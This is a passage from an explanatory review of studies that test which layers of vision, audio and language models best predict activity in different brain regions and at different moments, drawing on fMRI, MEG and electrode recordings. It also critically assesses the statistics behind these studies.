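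The first layers tended to predict V1 best, and the last layers tended to predict prefrontal regions best. The spatial score, which is the correlation between a location's distance from V1 and the depth of its best layer, was 0.38. Squaring this shows that distance from V1 accounts for about 14% of the variance in best layer. Neighbouring locations can still have very different best layers, and some regions can depart from the overall trend.

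Raugel and colleagues report that a correlation of 0.38 would arise by chance less than once in a million times. With one data point for each of their 15 regions, however, 0.38 wouldn't be statistically significant, so they must have counted many locations within each region. Neighbouring locations share both signal and noise, so the evidence is weaker than that probability suggests. Noise could also account for some of the correlation. Prefrontal regions are far from V1 and hard to predict, and if noise makes a voxel's best layer random, that layer's relative depth will average 0.5, which is much deeper than the typical best layer in V1.

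The match in time looks far stronger. For each layer, Raugel and colleagues found when it best predicted the MEG signal, then correlated these times with the layers' positions. They report this correlation as 0.96 in the text but 0.84 in the figure caption. They also report 0.84 for a different calculation, about training, so one of the two uses of 0.84 may be a copying error. Either way, the first layers matched the earliest brain responses and the last layers matched the latest. Prediction rose above chance about 70 milliseconds after a picture appeared and stayed there for up to three seconds, although the picture was on the screen for only half that time.

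DINOv3's scores for matching the brain's timing and its layout aren't directly comparable, even though the first is more than twice the second. The temporal score has one data point per layer, each averaged over many recordings, which removes most of the noise. The spatial score compares individual locations, whose best layers are noisy. A correlation between averages is usually much higher than one between the individual measurements.

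### The order of learning

Because Raugel and colleagues trained the networks themselves, they could track how the match with the brain developed during training. The temporal score reached half its final value after 0.7% of training, the average encoding score after about 2% (roughly 800 million pictures), and the spatial score after 4%. They hadn't expected the three scores to develop at different times and don't explain why.

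Regions also differed in when they reached half of their final encoding scores, with V1 and V2 first and prefrontal regions last. The correlation between a region's halfway point and its distance from V1 was 0.91. In the MEG data, the network also learned to predict the first 200 milliseconds of the response sooner than activity more than 1.5 seconds after the picture appeared, with a correlation of 0.84. Since each region's halfway point is relative to its own final score, a region doesn't count as late merely because the network never predicts it well.

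The slow regions also expand most between infancy and adulthood, have a thicker cortex, respond more slowly and contain less myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up nerve signals. The correlations between these properties and the halfway point ranged in strength from 0.71 for response speed to 0.88 for expansion. Raugel and colleagues suggest that training such networks could model how the visual brain develops. However, all four properties change together from sensory to association cortex, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The recordings also come only from adults, and a direct test would need recordings from children of different ages.

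At the start of training, both the spatial and the temporal score were negative because the deepest layers of a randomly initialized DINOv3 best predicted the early, low-level responses. Cichy and colleagues had found the same reversal in time with a random convolutional network. The two designs have little in common, so it seems that a network's layers match the brain's order only after training.

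Across the four smaller versions of DINOv3, the average encoding score rose only from 0.096 in the smallest to 0.107 in the largest, and most of the gain was in higher regions rather than in V1 and V2. Training on satellite or cell images made the network more brain-like on all three measures, but ordinary photographs worked better, even for V1. Early visual regions therefore seem to depend partly on features that almost any natural image contains, such as edges, and partly on features more typical of the scenes people see.

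### Two routes through the visual cortex

A single scale from V1 to the prefrontal cortex can hide differences between regions at similar distances. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, looked for such differences in the same Natural Scenes Dataset. They divided the cortex of each hemisphere into 180 areas and used similarity analysis to find those that group the pictures in the same way in different people. Three clusters stood out:

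- the early visual cortex, from V1 to V4;
- a ventral hub on the underside of the brain, which overlaps the parahippocampal place area and responds to the layout of scenes;
- a lateral hub towards the side of the brain, which includes the motion area MT and responds strongly to people and animals.

They then compared each cluster with every layer of 17 vision transformers from four families. The early visual cortex matched the shallowest layers best, and the match weakened with depth. The ventral hub matched layers throughout the networks about equally well, so its best-matching layer tells us little. The match with the lateral hub strengthened with depth and peaked in the deepest layers. On a map of best-matching layers, depth still generally increased from the back of the brain forward.

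The lateral hub is a problem for the idea that best layers follow the wiring of the cortex. MT receives direct connections from V1, so by wiring it is an early area, yet the deepest layers match it best. One possible reason is that the photographs didn't move, so MT had no motion to respond to, and its remaining activity may have reflected signals from higher areas about people and animals. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla found some support for the importance of such content. When they analysed only the roughly 35% of pictures without people or animals, the way lateral hub responses grouped the pictures was much less similar from one participant to another.

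Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla used these results to draw a network with two routes from the early visual cortex, one to the ventral hub and one to the lateral hub. The links come from similarities between areas, and each arrow points from the area with the shallower best layer to the one with the deeper best layer. The arrows therefore aren't separate evidence that signals flow in the order of the layers, and the two researchers say the arrows don't show anatomy or causation.

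Repeating the analysis on two smaller datasets from different people gave the same order of the three clusters, but with flatter layer profiles. In the first dataset, four people judged how pleasant they found photographs of complex scenes. In the second, three people saw single objects for half a second each. The second dataset gave weaker matches and even flatter profiles, and the lateral hub no longer stood out. Shorter viewing and noisier recordings may explain some of these differences. The content of the pictures probably matters too, because a region can show a clear best layer only if the pictures differ in ways that it responds to.

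Masked autoencoders, one of the four families, were an exception to this pattern. They learn by reconstructing the missing parts of a picture, and even their deep layers matched the early visual cortex fairly well. A network has to retain fine detail through all its layers to fill in missing pixels, but it can discard that detail if it only has to name the object. All four families are vision transformers, so the depth at which V1-like information fades depends on a network's training task as well as its design.

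The same study included 14 language models, which processed captions of the photographs. Their layers' match with the early visual cortex was close to zero or negative. They matched the lateral hub from the first layer, and this match rose over later layers to a plateau. A caption such as "two dogs on a beach" already names the animals, so a language model doesn't have to identify them from edges and shapes. A network's early layers can match sensory cortex only if the network's input is similar to the sensory input that the cortex receives.

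### Natural sounds

In *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior, Predicts Brain Responses*, Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network to recognise words and types of music. The two tasks shared the early layers and had separate later ones. The network performed about as well as human listeners and made similar mistakes. Kell and colleagues then used it to predict eight people's fMRI responses to 165 two-second everyday sounds. Middle layers best predicted responses in the primary auditory cortex, and deeper layers best predicted responses in the auditory areas around it.

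That was a single type of network trained on one pair of tasks. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) tested 19 networks. Nine were public models for tasks such as transcribing speech, removing noise and describing sounds in words. The team trained the other ten, which used two designs, to recognise words, speakers, musical genres, everyday sounds or several of these at once. They compared the networks with Kell and colleagues' brain recordings and with a second set from 20 other people who had heard the same sounds.

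Tuckute and colleagues compared 19 networks with a standard model of the auditory cortex, a fixed bank of filters that respond to changes in pitch and loudness. Fifteen of the networks predicted brain responses better than this baseline did. The other four, all public models, did worse, although they had learned from large amounts of audio. The researchers mapped the best layers of every network but left these four out when they averaged the maps and compared regions.

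In almost all of the remaining 15, the average best layer was deeper for the areas around the primary auditory cortex than for the primary auditory cortex. This held for both sets of recordings and for each of three surrounding regions, towards the front, side and back. These three regions did not clearly differ from one another, so at this resolution the order in hearing has two steps, fewer than the series from V1 to object-selective cortex. When Tuckute and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, the difference between primary and surrounding areas disappeared.

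Tuckute and colleagues' maps make the difference look larger than it is. The deepest layers almost never predicted a voxel best, so the researchers ended each colour scale just beyond the layer that was most often best. This makes the variation easier to see, but a colour at the deep end can represent a layer well before the network's last.

Similarity analysis and regression both matched the surrounding areas to deeper layers than the primary auditory cortex, so that finding is fairly secure. However, the two methods often chose different layers for the same region. Across the 15 networks and four regions, their best layers shared only 21% of their variance. Unreliable methods alone don't explain this difference, because the best layers from the two sets of recordings shared 87% of their variance when both were analyzed with regression and 94% when both were analyzed with similarity analysis.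 The exact layer that matches a region therefore depends heavily on how researchers measure the match.

### From the ear to the temporal lobe

If middle layers match the primary auditory cortex, early layers may match an earlier stage of auditory processing. Sound passes through more stages on its way to the cortex than light does, including the auditory nerve and the inferior colliculus, a cluster of neurons in the midbrain. fMRI has trouble measuring these small, deep structures. In *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks*, Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues (2023) instead used simulations of 50 auditory nerve cells and 100 midbrain cells. For the cortex, they used recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine people who listened to English sentences.

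The main network, HuBERT, learned from 960 hours of untranscribed speech by predicting hidden parts of the recordings. It has seven convolutional layers followed by 12 transformer layers. As a baseline, Li and colleagues used a regression on known properties of speech: its frequencies, loudness, pitch and phonetic features.

| Site | HuBERT's best layer | Variance explained, relative to baseline |
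|---|---|---|
| Auditory nerve (simulated) | Transformer layer 1 | +39.9% |
| Midbrain (simulated) | Transformer layer 1 | +76.3% |
| Primary auditory cortex | Transformer layer 1 | +3.4% (not significant) |
| Superior temporal gyrus | Transformer layer 10 | +23.0% |

The table shows a large step to the superior temporal gyrus and no order among the three sites before it. For both the nerve and the midbrain, the convolutional layers and the first four transformer layers predicted about equally well. The convolutional layers alone did suggest an order, since the earlier ones predicted the nerve better than the midbrain and the later ones did the reverse. But the nerve and midbrain responses were simulated, using fairly simple steps to compute them from the sound. The results therefore show that HuBERT's early layers resemble our best models of these structures, which may be easier to match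 than real neurons.

The primary auditory cortex doesn't fit the pattern. All 12 of HuBERT's transformer layers predicted it about equally well, and none was significantly better than the baseline. Yet Li and colleagues found that it seems to be a middle stage in how the auditory system combines sound over time, as expected. The auditory nerve and midbrain respond mostly to the last 100 milliseconds of sound, the primary auditory cortex to about the last 200, and parts of the superior temporal gyrus to 300 or more.

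This differs from the results with natural sounds, where most networks had a clear best layer for the primary auditory cortex. The recordings, sounds and networks all differ, so it's hard to say which caused the difference. Music, animal calls and machinery may vary in more ways than speech does, which would make it easier to tell layers apart.

The best layer varied even within the superior temporal gyrus, where Li and colleagues divided the electrodes into two groups. At 83 electrodes, activity lasted throughout a sentence, and layer 10 predicted it best, although layers 6 to 12 did not differ significantly. At the other 61, activity rose briefly when a sentence began. Layer 5 predicted this activity best, but it was significantly better only than layer 1. Nearly all of HuBERT's layers contain information about the start of a sentence, so colouring these electrodes as "layer 5" on a map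 would imply too much precision.

Deeper layers seem to match the superior temporal gyrus partly because they contain patterns specific to a language the listener knows. Li and colleagues played English and Mandarin to native English speakers who didn't understand Mandarin. A HuBERT model trained on English predicted this region better during English speech, and the gap between the languages roughly doubled from the convolutional output to transformer layer 10. For three native Mandarin speakers, a model trained on Mandarin predicted the region better during Mandarin speech, and the gap again grew with depth. A simple regression on sound frequencies showed no significant difference between the languages in either group.

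### Newer audio models

Most of the networks in Tuckute and colleagues' study date from before 2022. *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (Pepino, Riera and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same two sets of fMRI recordings with 36 models, including recent transformers trained without labels on speech, music and everyday sounds. Most of the newer models predicted the auditory cortex better than the older ones. Models that did better on six audio tasks, such as recognising emotions in speech and classifying music, also tended to predict the brain better. The correlation was about 0.9, or 0.7 without four particularly weak models.

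This is compatible with Nonaka and colleagues' finding that the layers of networks that recognize images better tend to match brain regions in a less brain-like order. Nonaka and colleagues also found that better networks predict individual regions better. Pepino and colleagues measured how well a model's best layers predict the brain, whichever layers those are, and didn't score the order of the matches across their 36 models.

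They did examine the order in one recent transformer, EnCodecMAE, which learns to fill in hidden stretches of sound. Early in training, layers 7 and 8 of its ten became less similar to the primary auditory cortex than most other layers were, but they stayed among the most similar to the region behind it. This division between primary and surrounding areas, which Kell and colleagues had also found, appeared within the first 100,000 training steps.

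The last layer of EnCodecMAE was an exception, remaining highly similar to the primary auditory cortex throughout training. Pepino and colleagues suspect the cause is how the model rescales its vectors, which may let local detail from early layers reach the last one. Nonaka and colleagues give a similar explanation for the disorder in networks with skip connections. The task may also contribute. EnCodecMAE has to fill in missing sound, much as masked autoencoders fill in missing parts of pictures, and the deep layers of those autoencoders are also similar to the early sensory cortex.

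Changes to a model don't always affect its layer profile. Al-Tahan, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Topographic constraints shape brain-like component structure in auditory models*, retrained one of Tuckute and colleagues' best networks so that neighbouring units would respond to similar sounds, as neighbouring neurons often do in the cortex. At each depth, the new versions and the original predicted the auditory cortex almost equally well, and all of them peaked around the third of four main groups of layers. The retraining did make the network's internal components more similar to those found in brain recordings.

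## Which layers of a language model predict which regions?

Studies of language models find that middle layers usually predict brain activity best when results are averaged over many regions. They also report that the best layer may vary by region, with earlier layers best for the auditory cortex and deeper ones for frontal and parietal regions. Either finding could hold without the other. If layer 12 of 24 were best for every voxel, middle layers would have the highest average, but the best layer would not differ between regions. The average could also peak in the middle if the best layer changed steadily from 1 to 24 across the cortex.

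Researchers have repeatedly found, in very different models, that the middle layers predict cortical activity best. The evidence that successive layers match regions in a particular order is weaker, and a study of 112 listeners in three languages found no order that the languages shared.

### Middle layers win on average

Jain and Huth (2018), in *Incorporating context into language encoding models for fMRI*, were among the first to predict brain activity from a language model's internal vectors, which depend on the preceding words, instead of from fixed word vectors. They used an LSTM, an older design that processes one word at a time. Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)*, and Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, found that middle layers predicted brain activity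 best.

The peak also appears in much larger models. Lei, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Think like the Brain?*, compared 14 language models, most with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, using brain recordings of Mandarin speakers listening to a 99-minute audiobook of *The Little Prince*. They estimated the response to each of the 1,577 sentences in 12 language regions, six per hemisphere. A middle layer usually predicted these responses best, and the last layer did worse. The estimates must be noisy, because a new sentence begins every 3.8 seconds on average and the blood response to each one lasts at least 12 seconds. But every layer predicts the same noisy responses, so the noise doesn't obviously favour the middle layers.

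Since the models in that comparison are transformers, the peak could be a result of their design. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025), in *Intermediate Layers of LLMs Align Best With the Brain*, therefore compared three transformers with a state-space model called Mamba and a hybrid of the two designs, all with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. A transformer uses attention to draw on each earlier word separately, whereas a state-space model keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with every word. The brain recordings came from eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book one word at a time. The designs didn't differ significantly in how well they predicted brain activity, and in all five models the middle layers predicted it better than the early and late ones.

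Proietti and colleagues also varied how much text the models received, from the current word alone to the last 640 words. The middle layers had a significant advantage at every setting of five words or more, but not with one word, and their scores kept rising as the context grew. The peak therefore seems to depend on information the model takes from earlier words. Speech sounds can't be the cause here, because the participants were reading silently.

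### Larger models peak at a smaller relative depth

"Middle" covers a wide range of positions. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer that best predicted brain activity in models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters and 6 to 80 layers. Their recordings came from 160 electrodes in eight epilepsy patients, who listened to the same half-hour podcast as the patients in Goldstein and colleagues' study.

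Large and small models often differ in training text as well as size, so the clearest comparison is within the GPT-Neo family, whose four models were trained on the same text. The smallest has 125 million parameters and 12 layers, and its average encoding score peaked about three-quarters of the way through the layers. The largest has 20 billion parameters and 44 layers, and for most electrodes the best layer was in the first quarter. In all four families that Hong and colleagues tested, the relative depth of the best layer fell as the logarithm of model size rose, though at different rates. Antonello and colleagues had seen the same shift with fMRI. Larger models also have longer vectors, but Hong and colleagues report that their results held when they compressed every vector to 50 numbers.

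The peak may hardly move in absolute terms, since three-quarters of the way through 12 layers is layer 9 and a quarter of the way through 44 layers is layer 11. Hong and colleagues suggest that larger models need about as many layers as smaller ones to build the representations that best predict the brain, and that the additional layers come after this point. If so, dividing the peak's layer number by the total number of layers makes a nearly fixed position look like a shift towards the input, and a relative depth of 0.5 can correspond to different stages of processing in a small model and a large one.

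A reviewer of the preprint *Scale matters* questioned how Hong and colleagues chose their electrodes. They kept those whose activity they could predict from GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors. This might favour sites that respond to individual words, and so make earlier layers predict best. But they used the same 160 electrodes for every model, so the choice doesn't easily explain why the position of the best layer changes with model size.

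### Evidence for an order across regions

Several studies have found that deeper layers predict regions further from the senses. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (Kumar and colleagues, 2024) compared fMRI recordings with BERT, a 2018 Google model. According to *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), BERT's middle layers best predicted the primary auditory cortex, while deeper layers best predicted the left middle temporal gyrus, the angular gyrus and parts of the frontal lobe.

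Mischler and colleagues (2024) used electrodes instead of fMRI in *Contextual feature extraction hierarchies converge in large language models and the brain*. They related each site's distance from sensory cortex to the layers that matched that site, much as Raugel and colleagues' spatial score does for vision. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, in which a deeper layer of GPT-2 outperformed the starting word vectors by the widest margin in frontal, temporal and parietal regions involved in comprehension.

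Comparing a model's starting vectors with one deeper layer can show where context matters most, but not whether a series of layers matches a series of regions. Studies that compare many layers sometimes disagree about which layer best matches a region. Kumar and colleagues found that the middle layers of BERT best predicted the primary auditory cortex, while Binhuraib and colleagues found that layer 0 of a small GPT-2 did. In both studies, language regions matched deeper layers than the auditory cortex did.

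Hong and colleagues found that, in their smallest GPT-Neo model, electrodes in the superior temporal gyrus had earlier best layers than those in the inferior frontal gyrus. The next larger model showed a similar trend, the third showed it only in part, and the largest didn't show it. They did find an order across regions in the largest model when they kept only the electrodes whose best layer was in its first half.

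| Region | Average relative depth of best layer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Superior temporal gyrus, middle | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Superior temporal gyrus, front | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Broca's area, front part (area 45) | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Temporal pole | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Broca's area, rear part (area 44) | 0.37 | 0.13 |

The first and last rows probably differ by more than chance, but the three between them are practically equal, and the temporal pole had six electrodes at most. Excluding electrodes whose best layer was late also weakens the evidence, because they are the most likely to depart from the order.

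A similar order appears when people play games. Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, used fMRI recordings of people learning the rules of simple video games by trial and error. They gave seven large reasoning models (language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer) a text description of each moment of play, with the colour and grid position of each object. The early-to-middle layers of these models best predicted visual regions, and later layers best predicted frontal and parietal regions.

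Botos and colleagues show this pattern in a chart that rescales each region's scores across the layers. As with the flat voxel earlier, rescaling can make tiny differences look large. They report no statistical test of the order. All seven models predict the same recordings of 21 people, so a chance feature of those recordings could affect the results for all seven.

### Three languages without a shared order

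The most detailed evidence against an order comes from Yang and colleagues. They analysed brain recordings from 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers, who each listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language for about 95 minutes. Lei and colleagues used the same Mandarin recordings. Yang and colleagues' main model was multilingual BERT, which has 12 layers. They averaged the brain signal within 400 regions of the cortex and 16 regions beneath it, and tested their predictions on ten-minute sections left out of the fit.

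For each pair of layers, they counted the regions in which one layer scored significantly higher than the other. The test takes the difference between the two layers' scores for each listener, then randomly flips the signs of these differences many times to find out how large the average difference can get by chance. For most pairs of layers, most regions showed no significant difference. Mandarin was a partial exception, since layers 5 and 6 differed from layers 10 to 12 in a small group of regions.

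BERT processes a whole sentence at once, so its vector for a word also depends on later words, which the listener hasn't heard yet. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the English analysis with two models that use only the preceding words. In the 12-layer GPT-2, 61 of the 66 pairs of layers showed no significant difference in any region, and each of the other five differed in one region out of 416. In Mistral, which has 7 billion parameters, about a quarter of the pairs differed in at least one region, and layers 1 and 14 differed in 58 regions. But even in Mistral, the best layers showed no progression from sensory to association cortex.

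Yang and colleagues found that encoding scores stayed much the same across the layers of multilingual BERT, even though the vectors from two layers became steadily less alike the further apart the layers were.

The best-layer maps also differed between languages. Early layers were the best predictors of the rear of the superior temporal gyrus in Mandarin, frontal regions in English and occipital regions in French. If the layers followed a common order from the ear to the association cortex, early layers should have been best for roughly the same regions in all three languages.

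Yang and colleagues then compared seven large networks of regions. The ranking of the networks was nearly the same in every layer, with the default mode network at or near the top. If early layers matched sensory cortex, the sensory networks would have ranked higher in early layers and the default mode network higher in late ones. This is good evidence against a broad shift with depth, but it is little evidence about hearing, because the seven-network scheme groups the auditory cortex with the areas for movement and touch. As a result, the average for that network was among the lowest even though the primary auditory cortex had the highest scores in the brain.

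To check whether the best layers were stable, Yang and colleagues drew 5,000 new samples from their listeners, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and found each region's best layer in every sample. The layer that was most often best matched the original best layer 92% of the time in English, 91% in French and 88.5% in Mandarin. They also measured how consistently each region had the same best layer across samples. This consistency was almost uncorrelated between languages, with values from 0.001 to 0.022.

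The high agreement is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. If layer 7 narrowly beats layer 8 in the original data, it might win 52% of the samples and layer 8 the other 48%. The most frequent winner would still match the original, even though layer 8 won almost as often. The samples also vary only the listeners, so they can't show whether a different story would give the same best layers.

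The low correlations are also limited because they compare how much better the best layer predicts each region than other layers do, not which layer is best. Deep layers could predict frontal regions best in all three languages, but by a wide margin in English and a narrow one in French. Correlating each region's best layer across languages would have been a more direct test.

Fixed word vectors did at least as well as the layers of multilingual BERT. For English, the average encoding score was 0.0197 with FastText, a set of vectors that ignore context, 0.0157 with BERT's own starting vectors, and 0.0141 with its last layer. Yang and colleagues write in their discussion that the last layer scored higher than the starting vectors, which contradicts the figures in their supplement. When they put both sets of BERT vectors into one regression, the last layer added information in 46 regions and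 the starting vectors in none. So context contributes something, but much of the score may come from information about individual words that every layer retains, which would explain why so many layers score alike.

None of this contradicts the middle-layer peak. Yang and colleagues describe their average profile as U-shaped, but they probably mean an upside-down U, since a U would make the middle layers the worst and they refer to those layers' superior performance.

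### What could explain the disagreement?

Yang and colleagues' encoding scores are very low, with the highest averages ranging from 0.016 to 0.038 across seven cortical networks and the regions beneath the cortex. Botos and colleagues estimate from Kumar and colleagues' charts that BERT scored about 0.08 in the inferior frontal gyrus and 0.12 in part of the temporal lobe. The comparison is rough, since the network averages include many regions that hardly respond to language. Still, if one layer scores 0.02, a layer that does 10% better scores only 0.002 higher.

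One of Yang and colleagues' checks suggests that their test would miss differences of this size. For the last layer of multilingual BERT in English, they replaced the fixed curve for the blood response with five delayed copies of the features. The average score fell by almost half, from 0.0141 to 0.0076, perhaps because each fit now needed 3,840 weights per region but had only about 2,500 scans. Yet a test of the same kind found a significant difference in only 46 of the 416 regions. The test might detect smaller differences between layers, because two layers of one model share more of their errors than these two methods do, but it could still easily miss a modest advantage for one layer in most regions.

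Averaging within regions could also hide an ordering of layers across the cortex. Yang and colleagues fitted their regressions to region averages rather than individual voxels, and they acknowledge that this could weaken local differences between layers.

Multilingual BERT also received only one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average. Proietti and colleagues found that the middle layers' predictions kept improving as the context grew to 640 words, so a longer context might have separated the layers more. The short context can't be the whole explanation, because they found an advantage for middle layers with as few as five words.

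The listeners heard one book for about 95 minutes, while each person in Cheng and colleagues' study heard about 20 hours of stories. Yang and colleagues suggest that context may matter less in *The Little Prince* than in a more demanding text, because the book has simple grammar and a fairly straightforward plot. Hong and colleagues had only half an hour of recordings and still found an order in their smaller models, but their electrodes could follow the response to each word, whereas each fMRI scan blends the responses to several words.

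Model size doesn't explain why the results differ. Hong and colleagues saw the clearest order in a model with 12 layers and didn't see it in one with 44. Yang and colleagues saw almost no differences between the 12 layers of GPT-2, but more between the layers of Mistral, a much larger model.

Low scores and limited data seem the most likely reasons Yang and colleagues found so few differences. With 112 listeners, they would probably have detected an order as clear as the one from V1 to object-selective cortex, but they might have missed a weak order or one that appears only in certain models and recordings.

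### How can a text model predict the auditory cortex?

An image network's input resembles what reaches the eye, but in the listening studies, people heard speech while the models received only a transcript. Even so, the primary auditory cortex had the highest encoding scores in Yang and colleagues' data. A text model can predict this region only because some properties of the transcript are correlated with the sound of the story.

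One such property is the word rate. A two-second scan might contain one word if the storyteller pauses and eight if they hurry, and more words usually mean more sound. If researchers add up the word vectors in each scan, the total contains this count. Let m be the average vector over all words, and write the vector of word i as m + dᵢ, where dᵢ is its difference from the average. For a scan with n words, the total is

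h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ = n × m + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

The first term is proportional to the number of words, n, so a regression can estimate the word rate from any layer whose average vector isn't zero. Averaging the vectors within each scan removes this term's dependence on n, except when a scan contains no words.

English speakers tend to say short grammatical words such as "of" quickly and without stress, while a noun such as "elephant" takes longer to say. A layer that separates nouns from grammatical words therefore also contains some information about how long and how loud each word is likely to be.

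A word's identity provides even more information about its sound. Whenever "ship" appears in an English transcript, the listener hears roughly the same three speech sounds. A transcript therefore provides most of the consonants and vowels, though not the storyteller's tone of voice. Hong and colleagues built a set of speech features without using the audio by looking up each word in a pronouncing dictionary and recording its consonants and vowels. A regression can learn similar associations between words and sounds from word vectors, if the vectors distinguish the words well enough.

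Early layers may have an advantage because their vectors identify the current word most directly, before attention has mixed in much information from other words. Deep layers may still encode the word's identity, but in a form that a weighted sum can't use as easily. This could explain why layer 0 of GPT-2 best predicted the primary auditory cortex in Binhuraib and colleagues' study, even though the model has done little or no processing at that layer that could resemble the processing of sound.

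The same reasoning fits the results for vision. The captions in Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla's study didn't specify where the edges in a photograph were, and the language models hardly matched the early visual cortex. The models in Botos and colleagues' study, which received text giving the position of every coloured object on the screen, predicted visual regions better than any other regions.

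### When the last layer counts words

A deep layer can also predict a region best for a simple reason. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) used fMRI recordings of 147 people listening to stories, along with GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2. They used conductance instead of the layers' vectors. Conductance estimates how much each word contributes, through a particular layer, to the model's prediction of the next word. They moved a ten-word window along the story one word at a time, so each word passed through ten positions and received ten scores per layer.

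Early layers, such as layers 1 to 3 of GPT-2 and layers 3 to 7 of Llama 2, best predicted many voxels in the primary auditory cortex and the upper temporal lobe. Further along the processing pathway, in the middle temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus, the best layer was early for some voxels and late for others. This looks like the early-to-late order that other studies report. But the last layer was also best for a large share of voxels in every region, including the auditory cortex.

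The last layer's scores contained almost no information about which words the storyteller had used. Nearly all of its conductance went to the most recent word in the window, whatever that word was, so each word's ten scores were close to nine zeros and a one. Adding them up for a scan with five words gives about nine zeros and a five, which is the number of words. On a best-layer map, voxels best predicted by the last layer would appear to match the model's most advanced stage of processing, although their activity might only follow how fast the storyteller was talking.

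The early layers gave higher scores to content words, such as nouns, than to grammatical words, such as "of". These two kinds of words also tend to differ in length and stress, which might help explain why early layers predicted the auditory cortex well.

Rahimi and colleagues checked whether simple properties of the sound could account for their overall results. They first predicted the brain activity from the sound's frequencies, its loudness and the word rate, and then added scores for how much each word mattered to the language model's predictions. Adding these scores improved the predictions of brain activity, both in the auditory cortex and beyond it. They didn't repeat the check for each layer because it would have taken too much computation, so their explanation of the last layer's success is based on what its scores contain, not on a direct test in the brain data.

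Most studies use a layer's vectors, which might contain much more information than its conductance. But word rate can also enter a regression through ordinary vectors, as the formula above shows. Rahimi and colleagues also note that Schrimpf and colleagues found a similar preference for late layers with ordinary vectors. A fairer comparison would include sound frequencies, loudness and word rate in every layer's regression and rank the layers by how much each one adds to the prediction.

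## Do deeper layers match later brain responses?

The evidence that successive layers of a language model match successive brain regions is mixed, but the layers might instead match successive moments within a region. A region could process each word in stages that resemble progressively deeper layers. In two studies with fast recordings, the match with brain activity tended to peak later for deeper layers, which supports this idea. But part of this order may arise simply because deeper layers contain more information about the next word.

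### Finding when each layer matches best

fMRI is too slow to test this, because the stages would be at most a few hundred milliseconds apart and the blood responses to successive words overlap. ECoG and MEG can follow activity from one moment to the next.

For the podcast recordings, Goldstein and colleagues cut out a four-second window around the start of each word. They measured the strength of fast electrical activity (70–200 cycles per second), which rises and falls with the firing of nearby neurons. They then fitted a separate regression at each of 161 time lags, spaced 25 milliseconds apart across the window. Each regression used one layer's vectors, compressed to 50 numbers each, to predict the signal averaged over the 200 milliseconds around that lag. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so there were 7,728 combinations of layer and lag per electrode.

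Averaging over a region's electrodes gives each layer a curve of encoding scores. If rₖ(τ) is the score of layer k at lag τ, the layer's peak lag is

τ*ₖ = arg max over τ of rₖ(τ),

and the lag-layer correlation is

corr(k, τ*ₖ).

The measure is positive if deeper layers tend to peak later. The height of each peak doesn't affect it, so the layers can peak in order of depth even in a region where a middle layer scores highest. In the inferior frontal gyrus, layer 22 scored highest, but layer 5 peaked before layer 25, and layer 25 before layer 45.

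### Results from electrodes

Goldstein and colleagues focused on the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL predicted as its first choice, and also analysed 1,808 words that were not among its top five. An earlier version of the study, *The Temporal Structure of Language Processing in the Human Brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2023), also reports the correlations for all words combined.

| Region | Electrodes | Predicted words | Unpredicted words | All words |
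|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superior temporal gyrus, middle | 28 | −0.24 (rank correlation) | −0.10 | 0.56 |
| Superior temporal gyrus, front | 13 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

For predicted words, the order is clear in every region except the middle of the superior temporal gyrus, which is the closest of the four to the primary auditory cortex. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that this region responds to speech sounds rather than whole words. But its correlation of 0.56 for all words makes the absence of an order less certain. The front of the same gyrus has one of the strongest orders for predicted words and none for unpredicted ones. Only the inferior frontal gyrus has a correlation above 0.8 in all three columns.

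The layers' peaks were furthest apart in the temporal pole, where layer 1 peaked about 100 milliseconds before the word began and layer 48 about 400 milliseconds after.

Llama 2 gave similar results. The order in the inferior frontal gyrus also remained when Goldstein and colleagues removed the part of every layer's vectors that pointed in the same direction as the best layer's vector. The correlations stayed above 0.75 when they changed the averaging window to 50, 100 or 300 milliseconds. *Author Correction* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2026) replaced a figure whose coloured plots had displayed incorrectly. The error didn't affect the results.

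They also tested four sets of traditional linguistic features: speech sounds, parts of words, grammar and meaning. These predicted brain responses less well than the language models did, and their peaks showed no significant order. But with only four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant, so they could easily have missed an order.

### Twenty-two models and ten hours of MEG

In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) used MEG to look for the same order. (Raugel also led the DINOv3 study, which found that deeper layers of a vision model match later responses to pictures.) They recorded three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks, and compared the recordings with 22 language models.

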